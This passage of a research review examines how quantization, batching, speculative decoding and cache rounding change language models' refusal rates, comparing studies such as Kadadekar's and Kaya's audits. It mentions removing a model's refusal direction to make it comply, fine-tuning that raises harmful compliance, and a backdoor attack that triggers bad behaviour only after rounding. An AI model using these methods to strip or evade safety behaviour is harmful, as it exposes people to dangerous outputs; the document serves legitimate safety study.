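The number of changed decisions therefore depends mostly on how many prompts have margins below about 2σ. That count is higher with coarser rounding, which increases σ, and with borderline prompts, which have smaller margins.

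Xu and colleagues apply the same model to refusal by assuming that a language model refuses when a weighted sum of its activations exceeds a threshold. The margin is then how far the sum exceeds the threshold. If all the harmful prompts have similar margins, the language model keeps nearly all its refusals until the noise is about as large as those margins, then loses most of them at once. If the margins vary widely, it loses refusals gradually as the noise grows. Xu and colleagues expect sudden loss in models where a single layer determines whether to refuse, and gradual loss where several layers contribute.

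### How well does the model predict flips?

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the formula on reward models, which developers use to score the quality of replies when training chat models. They ran the original models and their 4-bit builds on 2,985 pairs of replies and counted flips, the pairs that a build ranked differently from its original. The margin here is the difference between the two replies' scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the change in that difference between the original and the build. Both can be measured without counting flips, so the count is an independent test of the formula.

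The prediction was roughly right. In each of 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The formula always overestimated the number of flips, typically by 20 to 45%, and Shewale and colleagues could not explain the excess. The formula helps explain why small models are more fragile. Under one 4-bit scheme, the share of pairs with margins below 2σ was 24.9% for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 7.0% for one with 8 billion.

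The formula did worse on chat models that judge a pair of replies by answering "A" or "B". It predicted too few flips in two of six cases. For one 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Many of the changed decisions had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where flips should almost never happen. A refusal also depends on which token comes next, so it is more like answering "A" or "B" than giving a score, and the formula could underestimate lost refusals too.

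The margin helps predict which decisions will flip, even without the formula. On pairs that Shewale and colleagues held back for testing, a decision that flipped had a smaller margin than one that didn't about 93% of the time. The normal distribution doesn't improve this result, because any rule that ranks decisions by margin does equally well.

In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a model that makes each decision in a single pass, the effect of compression depended on the test items. Only 4% of items similar to the model's training data had margins below 1, compared with 59% of items from public test sets, and the same compression flipped more decisions on the public sets. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the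 overall bias score stayed the same, and the switches were strongly associated with the model's uncertainty.

### Does rounding push decisions one way?

The formula assumes that the disturbance is as likely to raise a margin as to lower it. This seems about right for close decisions. Felicio found that the margin fell in a median of 50.4% of such cases across 372 compressed or otherwise altered models. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) used school mathematics to test two models that fill in many tokens at once. When the margin was below 0.1, about half of the choices flipped, 47% in one model and 51% in the other.

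Larger margins often shrink, however. In *HiFA4* (2026), direct rounding of the attention calculation to 4 bits narrowed the typical margin even on questions that every version answered correctly. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, Wu and colleagues found that margins in 16 language models shrank by a roughly constant proportion. This is compatible with the coin toss, because if every margin shrinks by 10%, a margin of 10 loses 1 and a margin of 0.1 loses only 0.01. Shrinking can't reverse a decision by itself, but it means that less noise is needed to reverse it. Shewale and colleagues also saw margins shrink, although allowing for this didn't improve their predictions on new data.

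Rounding can lower the refusal rate even if it isn't biased toward answering. One 4-bit version of a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model changed 133 correct decisions to wrong ones and 71 wrong decisions to correct ones. It flipped about 5% of the correct decisions and about 19% of the wrong ones, but accuracy still fell by 2.1 points because there were seven times as many correct decisions. Similarly, if a model refuses nearly every harmful request, rounding can turn many refusals into answers, but there are few answers it can turn into refusals.

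### Counting changed tokens

Developers who compress a model usually report how far its token probabilities moved, not how many of its choices changed. Two common measures are total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the original gives to token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the build's, then at each position

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

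Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Suppose the original gives "I" 70% and "Sure" 20%, and the build gives them 60% and 30%. The total variation is 0.10 and the KL divergence is about 0.027. If the build moved half as much probability, total variation would halve to 0.05, but KL divergence would fall by about three quarters, to 0.007.

Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models, with 1 to 72 billion weights, against the originals. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted the positions where their most likely next tokens differed. The ratio of the share of changed tokens to the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average total variation of 0.02 means roughly 2% of token choices changed.

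This pattern has been observed, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed. Felicio proves the weaker result that the top token can change only where total variation is at least half the gap between the two leading probabilities. In the example above, the gap is 50 percentage points, so "Sure" can't overtake "I" unless total variation reaches 0.25.

Average KL is a poorer guide than total variation to how many tokens change, because that number grows with the square root of KL and reports average the KL values before the root is taken. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text one token in ten has a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none. The averages are equal, but the first text would have about three times as many changed tokens. When copies of different models were compared on different texts, the copy with the lower KL had changed more tokens in 10.8% of comparisons,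 and the copy with the lower total variation had done so in 1.3%. For one model on one text, the figure for KL was only 0.2%, so KL works well for choosing between two builds in the same report.

Neither Felicio nor Shewale and colleagues measured refusals. Felicio's models read a fixed text, so a changed token didn't affect later ones the way it would in a real reply. The number of changed tokens also doesn't show how much the changes matter. Two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered the model's score on mathematics questions by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. An average over a long text gives the first word of a refusal no more weight than any other word.

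### Why refusals may be easy to change

Earlier work that Kaya cites suggests that refusal could be unusually sensitive to rounding. Qi and colleagues (2025) found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. If the two most likely choices for one of those tokens are nearly tied, a small rounding difference can decide the whole reply.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Researchers find this direction by averaging the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, then subtracting one average from the other. Removing the direction produces a copy of the model that largely stops refusing, and Kaya used such copies to write the compliant openings in the forced-start tests. If one direction controls refusal, an error that moves the activations along it could affect many refusals at once.

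Other research has found several refusal directions in the same model. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* treats the two accounts as ends of a spectrum and argues that a model's place on it depends on how its developer trained it to behave as an assistant.

### Does the refusal direction explain lost refusals?

If rounding removes refusals by damaging this direction, the builds that lose the most should have the most altered directions. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The test compares the direction in each build with the original's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was above 0.97 in every build, which means that the direction turned by less than 15 degrees. Seven of the builds had lost at least 12 points of refusal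 while keeping their general quality:

| Build | Change in refusal rate (points) | Cosine similarity | Change in first-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | −68.2 | 0.980 | −0.394 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | −61.8 | 0.985 | +0.073 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | −55.5 | 0.995 | +0.083 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −22.7 | 0.991 | −0.052 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | −20.9 | 0.982 | −0.219 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −15.9 | 0.999 | +0.061 |
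| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −12.3 | 0.998 | −0.109 |

Phi-2 lost more than half its refusals, yet its refusal direction turned by only about 6 degrees. The direction's length stayed within 2.3% of the original's in all 11 builds.

The last column shows entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. Refusal rates fell by more than 60 points in both builds of Llama-3.2-1B, but the GPTQ build became more certain of its first token while the other became less certain. A check that looks only for falling confidence would therefore miss the GPTQ build. This result is still compatible with the margin model, because entropy measures uncertainty over all tokens, not the gap between refusing and answering.

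Kadadekar also found that these measures could not separate the dangerous builds from the others. That comparison is weak because the other group contained only two builds, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had lost refusals and general quality together. According to Chimeraforge's account, the experiment measured the direction at one layer, with 100 harmful prompts, and did not test whether intervening on the direction restored refusals. Still, the table shows that a build can lose refusals even when the direction is well preserved.

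Cosine similarity compares only directions. A prompt's activations can also move along an unchanged direction, towards refusing or complying. Kaya measured this movement just before the model began its reply or, after a forced opening, its continuation. With a forced compliant opening, the standard 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave more harmful replies than the original, and its activations moved 0.80 units towards complying, which fits the theory. However, the activations of an MXFP4 build also moved towards complying, by 0.61 units, as did those of a copy with random noise in its weights, and neither showed a significant change in behaviour. When the standard 4-bit build generated its own opening, its activations moved even further towards complying, by 1.42 units, again without a significant change in behaviour.

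The results for Llama-3.2-3B were also mixed. On jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit build complied 10.3 points less often and, as expected, moved 0.13 units towards refusing. A copy with twice the rounding error had the largest fall in compliance but moved 0.33 units away from refusing. Across all the builds, those that moved further towards refusing tended to comply less, but the correlation was only just significant in Llama-3.2-3B (−0.54) and not significant in Qwen2.5-3B (−0.44).

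The margin model can explain some of this. A shift along the direction changes a decision only if the prompt was already close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so the same average shift may change many decisions in one setting and none in another. The model can't easily explain the Llama copy that shifted towards complying but complied less, which suggests that refusal depends on more than this one direction.

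Another possibility is that the direction partly reflects whether the model recognises harm, not whether it refuses. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models represent recognition and refusal separately, so a build could recognise a dangerous request and still answer it. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones could capture both, and the recognition part might remain after rounding even if the model stops refusing.

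Kaya also describes a more direct test of margins by Razan and Shivam (2026), who measured how strongly a model favoured refusing at the first token. 4-bit rounding broke the refusals that the original model had favoured most weakly, as the margin model predicts. But treating the rounding as random noise in the weights predicted fewer flips than real rounding caused, so the margin was a better guide to which refusals would break than to how many.

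## Does quantizing the weights change how often a model refuses?

Studies comparing refusal rates before and after quantization have conflicting results. In Kadadekar's data, one small Llama model's refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points when GPTQ reduced its weights to 4 bits. Prasad and Pal (2026) found in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that seven of nine models resisted harmful requests at least as well at 4 bits as at 16. Kaya found that one model gave more harmful replies after quantization and another gave fewer. Some of the conflict comes from how the studies made their comparisons, but some remains even when the comparison is careful.

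### Large falls under AWQ and GPTQ

Kadadekar compared 51 builds of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Forty were GGUF builds with 16 to about 2.5 bits per weight, and eleven were 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. Each build received 220 harmful prompts. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from the research project that produced the data, lists 100 prompts from AdvBench and 120 from a set built around jailbreaks.

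Kadadekar also scored each build on ordinary tasks such as summarising a text, using BERTScore, which measures how close an output is in meaning to a reference answer. A build counted as a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its BERTScore fell by no more than 2, a change that someone checking only quality scores would miss. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds met this definition, with refusal rates falling by 12 to 68 points, and so did two heavily rounded GGUF builds.

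Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format, changed refusal rates much less. With a language model judging refusals, the rate changed by at most 2.73 percentage points, or 6 prompts in 220, in any of the six Q4_K_M builds. The largest change was 8.2 points at Q3_K_S (about 3.5 bits per weight) and 16.4 points at Q2_K (about 2.5 bits per weight).

However, the falls of 12 to 68 points come from a list of about 15 refusal phrases, while the 2.73 comes from the language-model judge. Banterhearts gives both counts for the four smaller models:

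| Model and method of counting | Original | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, keywords | 93.6% | 90.5% | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, judge | 100.0% | 99.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, keywords | 76.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, judge | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, keywords | 84.1% | 80.0% | 59.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge | 91.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
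| Phi-2, keywords | 58.6% | 55.0% | – | 3.2% |
| Phi-2, judge | 70.0% | 72.7% | – | 41.9% |

By the judge's count, the AWQ and GPTQ builds still refused less, but the largest fall in the table shrinks from 68 points to 44, and Phi-2's fall halves. Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M also shows a 10-point fall by the keyword list, but no change by the judge's count. Two of the seven flagged AWQ and GPTQ builds are of Mistral-7B. Only 23.6% of Mistral-7B's baseline replies counted as refusals by the keyword list, against 91.3% by the judge's count, so its keyword falls of 12 and 16 points are weak evidence about that model.

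One weakness of the judge's figures is that, for the two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B labelled replies from the GGUF builds while Gemma 3 12B labelled those from the AWQ and GPTQ builds. As a check, Kadadekar had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the earlier judge's 89.9% of the time, and every flagged build stayed flagged, so the change of judge probably doesn't account for the whole fall.

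### Did the builds differ only in their weights?

Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. The baseline was always an Ollama build, with 16-bit weights for four models and 8-bit weights for the two largest. The Q4_K_M comparison therefore changed only the weights, while the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons changed both the weights and the engine.

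The engine can affect refusals through the chat template, the text added around a user's message to mark where each turn begins and ends. A GGUF file contains its own template, while Transformers reads one from a separate file, and the two can differ. Banterhearts states that all builds of a model received the same prompts and templates, but does not describe how each engine applied them.

In the same project's *Conclusive Report 134-137* (Banterhearts, 2026), three small models scored between 4 and 25 points lower on safety when they moved from Ollama to 16-bit builds in another serving engine, either vLLM or TGI. The Ollama builds had 4-bit or 8-bit weights, so the builds with less rounding appeared less safe. The report attributes the difference to the chat templates. Its safety tests cover truthfulness and social bias as well as refusal, so the effect on refusals alone could be larger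 or smaller.

The quality scores are another reason to suspect the set-up. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.5 points on BERTScore and 27.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Banterhearts attributes the gains to the model writing longer and more fluent text once it stops refusing harmful prompts, but the quality tests used tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, where there should be little to refuse. There is no obvious reason why rounding a model's weights would make it so much better at these tasks, whereas a different template or engine could change both the quality scores and the refusals.

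Running the 16-bit models in Transformers on the same harmful prompts would separate the two causes. Kadadekar did load them in Transformers to measure their refusal directions, but the baseline refusal rates came from Ollama.

Comparing AWQ with GPTQ avoids most of this problem, because both ran in Transformers. By the judge's count, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 75.5% of the prompts under AWQ and 62.3% under GPTQ, so the rounding method probably affects refusals in that model. For the two Llama models, refusal rates under the two methods differed by 7 percentage points or less.

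Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) concludes that AWQ and GPTQ are "categorically more dangerous" than Q4_K_M on the models tested. The data support only the narrower claim that the AWQ and GPTQ builds, as run in these tests, refused much less than the Ollama builds. A user who switched from one to the other would have been exposed to that difference whatever caused it, but the data don't show how much of it came from rounding the weights.

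### Audits with smaller or mixed effects

Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the sampling temperature, which gave 161 combinations and about 322,000 replies. Six language models judged the replies. At 4 bits, the share of harmful requests that succeeded stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest defences to begin with, where the share rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

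Although all five of Kadadekar's AWQ builds refused less by the keyword count, the SmolLM3-3B result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AWQ itself destroys refusals. It fits the decision-margin model, in which models lose the most refusals when many of their refusals are close to the threshold between refusing and complying. It also suggests that the original model's refusal rate helps predict how well its refusals will survive rounding, although this is evidence from only one model.

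Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) tested the most builds, 66 quantized variants, and checked their language-model judge against human labels. According to Kaya, they found no method that was consistently the safest. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports similarly uneven results within a single model. On SORRY-Bench, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose at 4 bits but fell slightly at 8 bits, from 14.7% to 13.3%. The model's instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and compliance with deceptive prompts each got worse at a different rate, so a loss in one did not predict a loss in the others.

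Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct in *Q-resafe* and concluded that every quantization method they tried made models less safe. With AWQ, the success rate of harmful requests to Llama was 42.4%, which is 12.6 points above the original model's 29.8% under a comparable sampling setting. Their tables appear to show a much larger rise, from 0.3%, but most of it comes from a change in the test. The 0.3% is the original's rate under ordinary decoding, while the AWQ build faced an attack that varies the sampling settings until the model complies.

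An 8-bit AWQ build of the same model reached 39.1%, almost as high as the 4-bit one. Rounding to 8 bits introduces far smaller errors than rounding to 4 bits, so if rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit build should have been much closer to the original. Some other difference between the original and the AWQ builds may have contributed.

The other three methods in *Q-resafe* also train the model. AQLM fine-tunes it as part of the rounding process, LLM-QAT simulates rounding while it retrains all the weights, and QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of the rounded ones. Each method used only ten training examples. When the examples were harmless, harmful requests to Llama succeeded 18.5%, 16.9% and 42.3% of the time at 4 bits, respectively. The rates were almost the same at 8 bits (17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%), which suggests that the training caused most of the drop in refusals.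 When the examples contained harmful requests with harmful answers, the 4-bit rates for Llama rose above 70% for all three methods. Fine-tuning a 16-bit copy on the same examples would show how much, if at all, the rounding raised these rates.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya designed a study to remove these confusions, making every build of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B from the developer's 16-bit weights. Most builds ran in MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and Kaya compared them with the 16-bit original in MLX. Kaya compared the llama.cpp builds with a 16-bit baseline in llama.cpp, and sent them the prompts as token IDs so that a different template could not affect the results.

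Kaya also pre-registered the study, writing down the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before collecting the data. Kaya released the plan with the code but did not deposit it with a public registry. The plan's dated history is in a private repository, so readers have to ask for it to check the dates.

Each test compared two builds on the same prompts. Only prompts labeled differently under the two builds can make their refusal rates differ. If rounding has no overall effect, about half of these prompts should switch to refusal and half away from it. The McNemar test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

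When Kaya used the same eight-token forced openings as in the 8-bit test, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the 562 requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. On 68 prompts only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful, and on 33 only the original's was. After a correction for the number of tests, a split this uneven would occur by chance about two times in a thousand. The 4-bit build's rate was also higher than the original's with two forced tokens (17.6% compared with 10.9%) and with none (4.3% compared with 1.6%). Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change with eight forced tokens.

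Forcing the opening of a reply can detect weakened refusals, but it is not a realistic attack, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. In the other setting, the models therefore wrote their own openings in reply to 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.2-3B changed in the safer direction, complying with 45.0% of the prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a fall of 10.3 points when calculated from the unrounded percentages. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit build on 13. A split this uneven would have a probability below one in a million if quantization had no overall effect. The fall was about the same with replies three times as long. Kaya also found smaller falls with a different judge (7.2 points) and on SORRY-Bench (5.0 points). Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at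 recognising harm.

Kaya had first tried 200 other jailbreak prompts and used the results to choose which effect to test on the 400. On the 200, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction. An auditor who had stopped at the first 200 prompts would have reported a large loss of safety in that model.

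### Does the pattern of the rounding error matter?

One explanation for these results is that any disturbance of a model's weights shifts its refusal rate in the same direction. Qwen2.5-3B might answer more often, and Llama-3.2-3B might refuse more often. The details of the rounding would then hardly matter, and audits would disagree because they tested different models. The alternative is that the particular pattern of rounding errors determines whether a model refuses more or less often.

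Kaya tested this by making copies whose weights contained errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding but in other patterns. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices and $Q(W)$ is its rounded version, the rounding error is

$$E = Q(W) - W$$

Adding $E$ to the 16-bit weights recreates the 4-bit model without the 4-bit format. As a check, Kaya made this copy of both models, and its first token matched the real 4-bit build's on at least 99.5% of prompts. The other copies used altered versions of $E$:

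- The mirrored copy used $W - E$, so that every weight moved by the same amount as in rounding but in the opposite direction.
- Three shuffled copies rearranged the errors within each block of 64 weights. Each block kept exactly the same errors but applied them to different weights.
- Three Gaussian copies replaced the errors with random numbers from a normal distribution, scaled to the same overall size in each row of the matrix.
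- Two scaled copies used half the real error and twice the real error.

Kaya then repeated the test in which each model had shown a shift. The numbers are changes from the original in percentage points:

| Error in the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies after a forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
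| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random copies moved in both directions, with averages of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. If any disturbance of this size made Qwen answer more and Llama answer less, these copies should have moved in the same direction as the real builds. The mirrored copies moved in the opposite direction from the real builds. Neither mirrored result is significant by itself, but each is clearly different from the real build's.

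The mirrored copy also makes it possible to split a shift into two parts. If $s(E)$ is the shift that an error $E$ causes, then

$$\text{reversing part} = \frac{s(E) - s(-E)}{2}, \qquad \text{fixed part} = \frac{s(E) + s(-E)}{2}$$

The reversing part changes sign when the error does, and the fixed part stays the same whichever way the weights move. For Qwen, the reversing part is +4.6 points and the fixed part is +1.6. For Llama, they are −7.0 and −3.3. Up to about a third of Llama's shift could therefore be a general tendency to refuse more when its weights are disturbed, although the interval for that part just reaches zero.

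The results from the scaled copies are consistent with this. The shift in refusal rate grew steadily and almost in proportion to the error, from the mirrored error to twice the real error. This would be unlikely if the original shifts had come by chance from a few borderline prompts.

Work by Egashira and colleagues (2024), whom Kaya cites, makes the result easier to believe. They built models to behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. Their attack works only because the exact pattern of rounding errors can change a model's behaviour. Nobody chose the pattern in Kaya's models, so its effect on refusals was due to chance.

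### How much can six random copies establish?

The six random copies show that these models don't react to every disturbance in the same way, but six are too few to show that rounding errors differ from random ones. If the real rounding error were a seventh random draw, it would have a one in seven chance of producing the largest fall in Llama's compliance. Llama's random copies ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a draw of −10.3 would not be very surprising.

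Kaya reports that the real build's shift differs from the random average by 9.1 points for Llama, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 12.3. The interval comes from resampling the prompts, so it reflects how much the result might change with other prompts but not with six other random copies, which could change it considerably more.

The choice of experiments also makes a large gap more likely. Kaya ran the full set of controls only on the two combinations of model and setting in which the real build had already shown a shift. This selection is likely to make the real build look more extreme than random copies even if its errors are no different from random ones. Choosing the models and settings in advance and making dozens of random copies for each combination would make the comparison fairer.

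All three shuffled copies of Llama complied less than the original, by an average of 4.8 points, nearly half the shift seen with actual quantization. The Gaussian copies complied more, by an average of 2.5 points. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the errors in each block, and a Gaussian copy does not, so part of Llama's shift may come from the mix of error sizes that rounding produces rather than from which weight receives which error. With three copies of each kind, this could also be chance.

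The experiment therefore suggests that a model's name and the size of the error don't determine whether its refusals go up or down. A random error of the same size moved Llama's compliance by 6 or 7 points in some copies, so the effect on refusals may vary unpredictably from one 4-bit build to the next.

### Bits and likelihood are poor guides

If the pattern of the error matters, two builds with the same number of bits can behave differently. Kaya tested this with other quantization methods. The likelihood loss in the table measures how much worse a build predicts the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. A loss of 0.04 means the build gives each token about 4% less probability on average.

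| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: likelihood loss | Qwen2.5-3B: shift (points) | Llama-3.2-3B: likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B: shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |

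The standard, AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama have the same number of bits and similar likelihood losses, but their shifts range from −10.3 to +1.0 points. MXFP4 has the highest likelihood loss in both models, but produced no detectable shift in Qwen and the largest one in Llama. Using more bits didn't reliably help either. A 4-bit build of Qwen with smaller blocks uses 5.00 bits per weight and still gave 4.1 points more harmful replies than the original, while Q4_K_M at the same size gave no more than the original.

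Refusals can shift while likelihood barely changes. The copy of Llama with half the rounding error complied 5.8 points less often, yet its likelihood loss was only 0.005, which a normal quality check would probably not detect. In the scaled copies of both models, doubling the error made the likelihood loss about six times as large but less than doubled the shift in behaviour. This suggests that as the error shrinks, the likelihood loss disappears much faster than the change in refusals. The reason is probably that the original model's replies are already close to its most likely ones, and near that peak a small change in any direction barely affects the likelihood.

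The results for Llama don't fully fit the explanation based on error patterns. The MXFP4 build's errors are almost unrelated to the standard build's (cosine similarity 0.07), yet both builds made Llama refuse more, as did GPTQ. This is some evidence that Llama tends to refuse more under certain kinds of rounding.

### Do the audits fit together?

The most consistent results are for Q4_K_M. By a judge's count, it changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six of Kadadekar's models, and Kaya found no significant change in either of the two models tested. Both compared it with a baseline in the same engine. Neither explains why this format should affect refusal less than others. Kaya's version did not use an importance matrix, an optional step that many people who publish GGUF files add to protect the more influential weights, so the result may not apply to those files.

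Kaya's results also help explain the mixed findings of Prasad and Pal and of Kharinaev and colleagues. If quantization errors affect refusals differently in each build, an audit of many models should find some that refuse more, some that refuse less, and no method that is always best.

Refusals fell in all 11 of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, and in all eight of the very small models that Abbas and colleagues rounded to 4 bits, so the results within each set don't look independent. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, eight falls out of eight would happen by chance one time in 256. For Kadadekar's builds, the change of engine is a plausible common cause. For the models in Abbas and colleagues' study, which had at most 1.7 billion weights, size may be the reason, because smaller models have more decisions close to the line between refusing and complying, and 4-bit rounding damages them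 more. Kaya also tested one of Kadadekar's models, Llama-3.2-3B. In Kaya's tests, AWQ left its compliance with jailbreaks about the same and GPTQ lowered it, whereas in Kadadekar's data both methods lowered its refusal rate by more than 20 points. The two studies differed in prompts, block sizes and calibration texts as well as engines, so this comparison doesn't settle the cause.

These conclusions may not hold for larger models. Kaya's largest model has 4 billion weights, Kadadekar's has 7.6 billion, and the two in *Q-resafe* have about 7 billion each. Xu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights, but they rounded the cache, not the weights. Larger models could well lose fewer refusals under the same rounding, since Shewale and colleagues found fewer close decisions in larger reward models, but this extrapolates from models that score replies to models that write them.

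If a developer trains and safety-tests a model with 4-bit weights, the test already covers those weights. The developer needs a new test after adding low-precision training to a finished 16-bit model, as LLM-QAT does. The new model differs from the tested one in both its rounding and its extra training, so an audit needs a 16-bit model with the same extra training to separate their effects on refusal.

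## Do batching, kernels, restarts and a compressed cache change refusals?

A server can change a model's replies without changing the stored weights, by grouping requests into different batches, restarting after an update, using another kernel or engine, or rounding the key-value cache. When a model computes at 16 bits, batching and restarts usually change about 1% of decisions or fewer. Differences in default settings between engines can have a larger effect. Rounding the cache to 4 bits removed about 90% of one model's refusals.

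### Batching

Kadadekar ran four studies of batching, all with greedy decoding. The first gave the same prompts to three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, in batches of 1 to 32 requests. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about social bias, and the capability prompts were ordinary test questions. Varying the batch size changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels. On these figures, safety answers look more than three times as sensitive to batching as capability answers.

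Most of the apparent changes, however, were judging errors. Kadadekar read 63 candidate cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowers the estimate for the full set to about 0.16%. Some of the other cases were refusals that the model had reworded. The corrected rate is close to the 0.14% for capability labels, which are easier to judge automatically, so the original gap between the two rates may come largely from the judge. No second person checked the review.

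The second study covered 15 models and found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. Across all models, batching produced a net increase in refusals, turning 159 answers into refusals and 81 refusals into answers. The type of safety training did not predict how often a model's safety labels changed, but the share of its replies whose text changed did, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is inevitable, because a label can change only if the text does. An automatic judge assigned the labels, so models that reword their replies more often will also tend to have more false label changes.

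Kadadekar's third study tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters, using continuous batching with batches of eight. It found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm a shared batch in only 22.1% of cases. The study therefore makes a large effect unlikely but cannot rule out a small one.

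Of the 31 safety labels that changed in this study, 28 went from safe to unsafe. But there were only about ten changes in each of three conditions, and the same prompt may appear in more than one condition. Even an unbiased disturbance would cause more changes to unsafe than to safe in a model that refuses most harmful requests.

The fourth study tested whether rounding differences from batching caused the label changes. It used batch-invariant kernels, which remove those differences by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first study, using vLLM on one type of GPU. With the ordinary kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, while with the batch-invariant kernels no labels or texts changed.

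Since only the kernels differed, this is good evidence that the order of addition caused those 22 changes. It does not show how common such changes are, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped once. The other 33 did not flip again under the ordinary kernels, possibly because the hardware or software had changed since the first study. Batch-invariant kernels keep a build's replies the same however requests are batched, but those replies can still differ from the replies of another engine or of the original.

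### Speculative decoding

Many servers save time with speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model generates several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Under greedy decoding, a draft model with poor safety training shouldn't be able to steer the large model towards harmful answers, because the server keeps a drafted token only if the large model would have generated the same one.

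Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested speculative decoding in vLLM with three pairs of Llama and Qwen models. Of 2,859 replies, 267 differed in wording from those produced without a draft model, and 10 (0.35%) received a different safety label. The differences come from rounding, because checking several tokens at once changes the order in which numbers are added.

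For a harder test, Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful replies, until it refused only 2% of harmful requests when run alone. With this draft model, the large model's 4,006 replies matched character for character those it gave with a normal draft model. The algorithm guarantees this in exact arithmetic, so the experiment mainly shows that vLLM implements the algorithm correctly.

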